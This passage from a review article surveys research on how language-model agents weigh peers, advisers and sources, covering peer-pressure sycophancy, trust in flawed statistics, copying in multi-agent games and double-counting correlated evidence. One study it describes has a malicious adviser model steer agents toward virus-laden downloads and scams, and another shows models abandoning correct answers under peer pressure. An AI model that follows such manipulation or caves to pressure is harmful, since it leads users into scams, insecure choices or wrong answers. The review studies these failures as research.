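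The peers' record of agreement did affect the models' answers. When its peers chose the most plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5 per cent of its correct answers if those peers had never agreed with it, and 54.0 per cent if they always had. When they chose the least plausible wrong answer, the figures were 73.6 and 51.2 per cent. Past agreement also made the model somewhat more likely to accept a correction when it was wrong (72.5 per cent against 67.1).

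When peers who had always agreed with the model disagreed for the first time, it gave way about half the time. This may be reasonable, because those peers had been exactly as accurate as the model, so either side could be right. But the model gave up its correct answer about as readily for the least plausible alternative as for the most plausible one, which is harder to defend. With peers who had never agreed with it, the model resisted implausible answers more than plausible ones.

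Song and colleagues emphasize that models lost more correct answers than they gained, but the study's design makes this likely. A peer repeated the model's answer, gave a plausible wrong answer, or gave a third answer, which was correct if the model had been wrong and implausible if the model had been right. These three behaviours were equally common, so a peer was right only a third of the time, whatever its record. Any model that is right more often than that on its own would usually lose accuracy by following a peer, though the prompt did not mention this. The five models tested also had at most 14 billion parameters, so the title's claim is more general than the evidence supports.

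### Noticing a bad source and following it anyway

Some models can recognize bad evidence but still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as customer retention. One source disagreed with the rest and supported its figure with a description of its method and some statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when it should have been about 3.5 points.

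The models identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time when Pradhan and Goley showed them that claim alone and asked for a statistical review. They did less well with an implausibly high correlation and rarely spotted an impossible *p*-value. In the conversation, where they had to settle on an estimate, they gave sources with impossible statistics nearly as much weight as sources with valid ones. The models that showed their reasoning endorsed the source 48 to 77 per cent of the time even after questioning the narrow interval.

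The description of the method seems to have been the main reason the models found the source credible. When asked which source was most credible, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with impossible statistics 84 per cent of the time, but chose the same source 97 per cent of the time when that source gave a method and no statistics. The impossible statistics therefore made the source somewhat less credible to Opus, but they made it more credible to Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose it 74 per cent of the time without them and 90 per cent with them.

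Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions, including a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism, because every model that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones in at least one condition. Their figures are more encouraging. They scored the weight a model gave to a dissenting source from 0, when the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, when it matched the dissenter. The weight given to valid statistics minus the weight given to impossible ones measures how well a model distinguished them.

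| Model | Difference without added instructions | Difference with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The difference grew in all six models. This suggests that the models can use their ability to detect errors when the prompt directs them to, but a checklist written by someone who already knows the flaw is not a practical defence.

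Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar gap when models had to act. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best of several online offers while avoiding a scam, or pick the code change that repaired a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions. The six models weren't told whether these suggestions were meant to help or mislead them.

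In Robinson and colleagues' study, agents succeeded in about 71 per cent of tasks without advice. Helpful advice raised this by 20 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Yet when asked to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, the agents gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They seemed to recognise the malicious advice as bad but followed it anyway. The study used only 24 tasks, and asking for a rating may make an agent examine a suggestion more closely than it otherwise would. Still, the drop under malicious advice was large and appeared in every model.

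Robinson and colleagues then built software that collects the agent's rating, its own preferred action and the adviser's suggestion in separate conversations. The software keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, starting at 0.5, and follows the adviser over the agent only when this estimate is higher than the agent's usual success rate. This method recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice but removed 17 of the 20 points gained from helpful advice.

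Those results are close to what the agents achieved without any adviser, and the formula explains why. If the first suggestion gets a positive rating *v*, the estimate rises to 0.5 + *v*²/4. The average helpful suggestion would raise it only to 0.57, and an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would follow the adviser only after a rating above 0.89. The shopping and code tasks each involve one decision, so no later suggestion can raise the estimate further. In these tasks, the software protects agents mainly by ignoring the adviser. Testing whether it can learn whom to trust would require a longer series of tasks.

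### When measures of trust disagree

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* compares questionnaire answers about trust with behaviour in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The experimenters tried to build trust between two copies of a model through friendly small talk, a prewritten conversation, or an instruction that they had a close relationship. They then gave one copy an 18-item questionnaire about its trust in the other, had it play investment games, or had the other copy try to change its mind on a contentious question.

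*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* found that small talk made models more easily persuaded by the same arguments. It also raised some questionnaire scores, most clearly GPT-4o's answers about faith in its partner. But across the different ways of building trust, correlations between the three types of measure (persuasion, questionnaires and investment) ranged from weak to strongly negative. For example, small talk combined with a trusting instruction ranked highest for persuasion and lowest for investment.

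These correlations compare ways of building trust, with scores averaged over the three models, so they don't show that a model which reports more trust than another will rely on its partner less. The measures are also affected by different things besides trust, such as generosity in the investment games and uncertainty about the question in the persuasion test. Social scientists disagree about how closely such measures correlate in people, too.

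Even so, a questionnaire is not a reliable way to predict whether an agent will hand over money or accept a false claim. Schuster and colleagues found the same problem with a more direct question, asking their 13 models which of two sources was more credible and comparing the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but significantly favoured the other in its choices.

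However, a model's reports are sometimes a better guide to the source than its actions are. The agents in *Under the Influence* rated suggestions accurately but then acted badly, so their ratings were good evidence about the adviser but didn't reliably predict what the agents would do.

### Part of calibration, or a response to words

Sensitivity to labels could be a useful component of calibrated trust, because a job title, a financial interest or a stated accuracy rate is often the only evidence a model has about a new source. Most of the responses described here go in a sensible direction. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from two openly available models. The models then also responded less to corrections from reliable sources, while their other abilities stayed largely intact. Deferring to a user therefore seems to rely partly on the same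 mechanisms as updating on good evidence.

Models may instead react to certain words in a fixed way. The effects of small talk, repetition and scientific-sounding methods support this reading, since none of them depends on whether the source is right. Both readings can be true of the same model, and they predict the same behaviour when the model first encounters a source. As the model gains experience of the source, a label that works as a prior should matter less, while a fixed response should stay the same size.

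An experimenter could test this by giving two partners opposite labels and identical records. Suppose an "expert" label has the same effect as having seen the partner be right 18 times out of 20, a "novice" label has the same effect as 10 times out of 20, and both partners are then right 60 per cent of the time.

| Rounds experienced | Estimate for the "expert" | Estimate for the "novice" | Difference |
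|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 10 | 80% | 53% | 27 points |
| 40 | 70% | 57% | 13 points |
| 200 | 63% | 59% | 4 points |

How fast the difference should shrink depends on how much evidence the label represents, so the prompt should say what the label is based on, such as a test of 20 questions. The model must also be unable to check the partners' answers for itself before the result arrives. Otherwise it could ignore both the label and the record.

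Several experiments described earlier paired a partner's label with a track record. The label changed how much models relied on the partner in the 50-round trust game, when partners were marked as human or AI; in Guan's log, when a forecaster credited a river spirit; and in *Social Priors*, when a random device replaced a person. But ChatGPT-3.5 may never have seen the earlier rounds of the trust game, and in the other two experiments the model read a finished record, so it received the label and all the evidence at once. An experiment would show whether experience ever outweighs the label if the model interacted with the labelled partner round by round and its reliance was measured after each result.

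## Learning by observing and copying peers

Trust games and track records mainly test whether a model learns about its partners. A model can also learn from other agents by watching what they do and copying what works. Copying means the model doesn't have to search for a solution itself, but it depends on another agent having searched first.

### Why a group can copy too much

In a tournament Rendell and colleagues reported in 2010, strategies competed in a simulated world with many possible behaviours. In each round, an agent could innovate (learn a new behaviour and its payoff), observe (see a behaviour another agent is performing) or exploit (collect the payoff of a behaviour it knows). The strongest strategies relied heavily on copying. Copying makes sense because agents tend to exploit the best behaviour they know, so a copied behaviour is usually better than one picked at random.

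Rogers pointed out in 1988 that copying can help the individual who copies without helping the group. If everyone copies, nobody discovers anything better to copy. Suppose conditions keep changing, and each agent can either search or copy. An agent that searches always finds the best current option, worth 10 points, but loses 3 points for searching. Copying carries no deduction, but the copied option is worth 10 points only if the other agent has just searched, and 5 if that agent was also copying. When nine agents in ten search, a copier expects 9.5 points and a searcher gets 7, so the copier does better. A copier's expected score falls as more agents copy, and reaches 7 when 60 per cent of them do. Everyone then averages 7 points, as they would if nobody could copy.

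### Teaching arranged in advance

This problem did not arise in an early Google project on language models, because none of the models decided whether to copy. In *Social Learning*, Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to pass on knowledge without revealing private data such as text messages. "Teacher" models, each with private examples of a task, wrote instructions or made up new examples for a "student" model to read in its prompt. In most experiments with made-up examples, the student received a random selection of them.

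With 16 made-up examples, the student did about as well as with 16 real ones on four of six tasks. It did worse on the two versions of spam detection, scoring 88.0 per cent on one of them, compared with 96.5 per cent with real examples. Some of the made-up mathematics examples had wrong solutions, but this did not lower the student's score, so it had probably learned mainly how to set out an answer. The experiment couldn't show whether a model can choose a good teacher, because the student had no choice of teacher. The teachers' data were also random samples from the same set, so no teacher was better than the others.

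### Ten agents and 25 options

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let models decide whether to copy a peer, and which one. Ten agents, all running on the same model, played 100 rounds with 25 options. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs varied around it. In each round, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and the payoff from it before choosing an option itself. Each agent played for its own reward.

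Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for everything, including its reasoning about whether to observe a peer. It couldn't save unused tokens, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing. Jha and colleagues compared these groups with groups of "solo" agents, which ran on the same model but couldn't observe anyone.

Their main measure is the advantage at matched cost:

advantage at cost *C* = reward per agent with observation − reward per agent without it, when both groups have spent *C* tokens

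The measure compares what observing and solo agents earn per round once they have used the same number of tokens. If observing agents use 3,000 tokens per round and solo agents use 2,000, an observing agent reaches 200,000 tokens by about round 67 and a solo agent by round 100, so those are the rounds compared. The measure counts every agent's tokens, so the group's total includes the tokens used to make a discovery, even if other agents can then copy it with almost no tokens. Reward per token is less reliable, because a group can improve it just by giving up the search early.

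Jha and colleagues first tested whether observing peers could help. They used the UCB rule described earlier, which favours options with high payoffs or few trials. One program applied the rule only to the options. A second program also used it to decide whether to observe a peer, and which one. The second program earned 25.68 more per agent over the 100 rounds, mostly because it found good options sooner. Neither program uses tokens, so this shows that peers' choices contained useful information, but not that the information was worth the tokens a language model had to use to get it.

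The table shows how access to peers changed the results of three language models, with standard errors for the first measure.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference at matched cost was statistically significant, and the fall in reward per token was significant only for GPT-OSS-20B. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for that model. For Qwen and Ministral, the results are too noisy to rule out a useful gain. Even the program that observed peers had an advantage of only about 0.14 per choice by the last round, the same as the estimate for Qwen.

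### Good copies and poor results

GPT-OSS-20B did badly because its groups quickly settled on a few good options and stopped trying the others, as Rogers's argument would predict. The quality of the copied options was not the cause, since in 93.2 per cent of the cases where a comparison was possible, the copied option had a higher average payoff than the best one the agent had found on its own.

Qwen's agents spent so long deciding whether and whom to observe that they made a choice in only 81.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 98.1 per cent for solo agents. Their total reward was still slightly higher, so they must have earned about 23 per cent more per completed choice. This figure may overstate the benefit of observing, because they may have missed mostly early rounds, when agents earn less anyway.

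Jha and colleagues tried to repair each fault separately, and applied the same repairs to solo groups for comparison. The first repair reserved half of each agent's tokens for making its choice. The share of choices that Qwen's agents completed then rose by 19.5 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral earned slightly more with peers than without, but not reliably, and GPT-OSS-20B still did worse with peers.

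The second repair blocked observation in a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent try an option it had neither used nor seen. GPT-OSS-20B's groups used a wider range of options, but again no model reliably did better with peers. For Ministral, the forced search raised the average reward per round by 1.03 without peers and by 0.33 with them. It also made Ministral's agents miss more rounds, especially when they could observe peers, so the two repairs are worth testing together.

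A narrow search does not always reduce earnings. In another version of the game, with practically unlimited options, all three models discovered fewer options on their own when they could observe peers. But GPT-OSS-20B, which had lost the most in the first game, earned 0.82 more per round with peers (standard error 0.47). This gain nearly disappeared when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

### Copying instructions that agents can improve

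The 25 options never improved, whereas people often improve what they copy. Jha and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with skill files, written instructions that an agent reads before a task. Groups of five agents started with the same file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, retest one, leave its collection unchanged or copy the skill a peer had just used. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark in which every answer must meet several requirements that software can check.

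At matched cost, groups with access to peers scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo groups for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher for GLM-5.3-Flash. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.85, so neither difference is clear evidence of a gain. GLM improved sooner with peers, averaging 1.31 points more over the run, but its solo groups had nearly caught up by the end.

GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens for learning because its agents often copied a skill instead of revising one. Part of this reduction comes from the rules of the experiment, since a copied skill already had a score, while the software had to test each new revision on 100 examples.

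Agents built on each other's work. By the end, 83 per cent of the skills in use in GPT-OSS-120B's groups, and 57 per cent in GLM's, included a revision that one agent had copied from another and an agent had then revised again. But all five skills in a GPT-OSS-120B group typically came from a single first revision, compared with nearly five separate ones in a solo group. This loss of variety did not clearly lower the final scores, though it might matter in a longer run.

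An experiment can easily exaggerate the value of copying if solo agents have fewer options than agents with peers. In a scheduling task with eight ready-made skill files, agents with peers did better than solo agents that had to keep the file they started with. Most of that advantage disappeared once solo agents could also choose from all eight files.

### Copying, copying selectively and gaining from it

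Saying that models "learn from their peers" could mean only that they copy them, that they choose well whom and when to copy, or that they benefit from copying. The models in these experiments did copy, GPT-OSS-120B's agents in 36 per cent of rounds and GLM's in 8 per cent.

It is less clear that the agents copied selectively. The 93.2 per cent figure for GPT-OSS-20B does not establish good judgement, because an agent could get a similar result by copying at random. If it has tried one option itself and copies a peer that has settled on the best of ten others, the copied option will be better 10 times out of 11. The prompts also always listed peers in the same order, so an apparent preference for one peer may be a preference for that peer's position in the list.

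Choosing a peer carefully may not have mattered much. Jha and colleagues also used simple programs to decide when to copy a skill file and from which peer. A program that chose at random did about as well as one that used peers' past scores, possibly because copying had left the peers with nearly identical skills.

Timing seems to have mattered more. GLM's agents mostly copied early in the run. When Jha and colleagues gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, GLM finished 2.42 points higher if the chances were spread over the run than if they all came in the first ten rounds. When the chances were spread out, 96 per cent of the copied skills had already been revised, compared with 79 per cent when they all came early. GLM's agents therefore probably did not copy at the best times when they made the choice themselves.

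The data do not show that the models gained from copying when token use was matched. However, the two programs that decided when to copy used 76 to 78 per cent fewer learning tokens than a program that searched alone, and their final scores were within about a point of its score. Copying can therefore save tokens, and models may be weak at deciding when to copy. This conclusion applies to a narrow range of models. The game with 25 options used small open models, Jha and colleagues chose the two larger ones partly because they were cheap to run, and every group consisted of copies of one model.

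### Choices made in sequence

Agents in these games could see how well a peer's choice had turned out. In other settings, they often see only what others chose and have to guess why. Suppose buyers decide one after another whether to buy a new car, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time and sees what earlier buyers did. An undecided buyer follows their own tip.

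If the first two people buy the car, the third should buy too, even after getting a tip that it is bad, because it is still 70 per cent likely to be good. The fourth buyer learns nothing new from that purchase, so from then on everyone buys regardless of their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade. If the car is bad, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two tips are both wrong and everyone buys it.

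In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play such buyers and compared their beliefs with those Bayes' rule would give. The models underreacted to tips that agreed with their existing beliefs and overreacted to tips that contradicted them. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a cascade needs a stronger public belief to start among these models than among Bayesian buyers. If so, a bias that makes each buyer less accurate could help the group, because more buyers would act on their own tips and later buyers could learn from their choices.

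*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) is less reassuring. Its agents took turns choosing items from a catalogue and could see how many earlier agents had recommended each one. The experimenters repeated the experiment several times with the same catalogue, and also had agents choose without seeing recommendations. If different items become popular in different runs, early chance events must have had a lasting effect.

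A behavior can cascade through a group of agents without the agents learning anything about each other. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The experimenters measured how a single agent responded to different numbers of shares, and could then predict how far posts would spread through a whole network. A fixed response to the number of shares was enough to explain the spread, so the spread of a habit or an answer through a group of models is not in itself evidence of social learning.

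### Groups that average their beliefs

Agents can also tell each other directly how confident they are. In one theory of how beliefs spread through a network, called non-Bayesian social learning, each agent first uses Bayes' rule to update on its own evidence. It then averages its belief with those of its neighbours:

new belief in an answer ∝ product of (each agent's belief in that answer)^(weight of that agent)

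The product includes the agent's own belief. The weights add up to one and represent how much the agent trusts each source, including itself.

Suppose two agents each think that one of two answers is 80 per cent likely. Averaging leaves them both at 80 per cent, which is right if one was only repeating the other. If they started from even odds and had independent evidence, the correct figure would be 94 per cent. Averaging therefore never counts the same evidence twice, but it gives too little weight to agreement between independent sources.

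In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues compared this theory with networks of 12 and 23 agents running on gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to work out which of three films a series of tags described. In each round, an agent updated its belief after reading a new tag, then revised it after seeing its neighbours' beliefs. Over 15 rounds, the agents' beliefs stayed close to the theory's predictions and settled on the right film.

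This is good evidence that a model can combine probabilities sensibly when it gets them in a tidy list. But the two prompts in each round corresponded to the theory's two steps, which made the results more likely to match the theory closely. Firsova and colleagues also gave every neighbour the same weight in their calculations. Since no agent was designed to be less reliable than the others, the experiment couldn't show whether a model learns to give a bad source less weight.

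*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such theories wrongly assume an agent takes in everything its network shows it. It cites earlier work in which agents moved towards the most confident peer even when a minority had better support. Both accounts could hold in different situations, because a few probabilities are much easier to average than a long discussion.

### Correcting for a shared source

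People often fail to notice that two opinions have the same origin. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) asked participants to imagine landing on one of two planets, one where two thirds of the fish were blue and one where two thirds were red. Over ten rounds, each participant occasionally caught a fish and could see how strongly two other players, B and C, favoured each planet, but not what B and C had caught.

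In some conditions, participants knew that C could see B's judgements. A naive learner would still treat B and C as independent sources, while a learner who corrected for the connection would work out how much of C's opinion had come from B.

In the first experiment, B and C were computer players. The naive model best fit 48 per cent of the 146 participants, and the correcting model 24 per cent. Both models allowed for people's tendency to repeat their previous answer. When participants knew that C could see B, the evidence favoured the red planet, but only 34 per cent chose it in the last round. In a second experiment, B and C were real people. When C could see B, the naive model best fit 62 per cent of participants and the correcting model 10 per cent, but these were only 13 people and 2 people.

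Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models a similar numerical problem. Huang and colleagues had trained small models to count each observation once, whereas these models had no special training. Each prompt contained six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The prompt specified which reports shared a source and the correlation between their errors.

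Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their correlation is 0, and one report if it is 1, since they are then copies. The table shows the weight the models gave to three agreeing reports at two correlations in between, measured in independent reports.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
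| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku gave three copies of a report a combined weight of 2.914, close to the 3 that would be correct for three independent reports. If yes and no were equally likely at first, this would raise the probability of yes to 86 per cent instead of the correct 65. Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, but Shao and colleagues had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so the difference may be due more to that setting than to the models themselves.

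The results do not show that Opus and Sol are better than people at noticing a shared source. Participants in the planet experiments had to infer what evidence another player's opinion was based on, while the models received all the numbers they needed for an exact calculation.

Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count only the first report from each source. This rule is correct when the later reports are copies of the first, but it discards evidence when the reports have independent errors. When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers went from almost exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. Luna's answers matched the rule in only 165 problems, but were slightly more accurate than before. Advice to ignore repeated reports from a source can therefore harm a model that was already weighing them correctly.

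When the prompt doesn't give the correlation between reports, a model may recognise that they are connected and still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found this with medical evidence. A later analysis of a trial can add useful detail, but it is not a second trial, and models overweighted it as support even when they recognised where it came from.

Agents that run on the same model share an origin that prompts may not mention. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes if they had the same developer or base architecture, or if they were individually accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three agents with the same model family or document collection may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. Suppose three copies of a model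 are each right 65 per cent of the time, with errors correlated at 0.6, as in one of Shao and colleagues' conditions. If all three agree on a yes-or-no question that started at even odds, their answer is 69 per cent likely to be right. An agent that treated them as independent would put the probability at 86 per cent.
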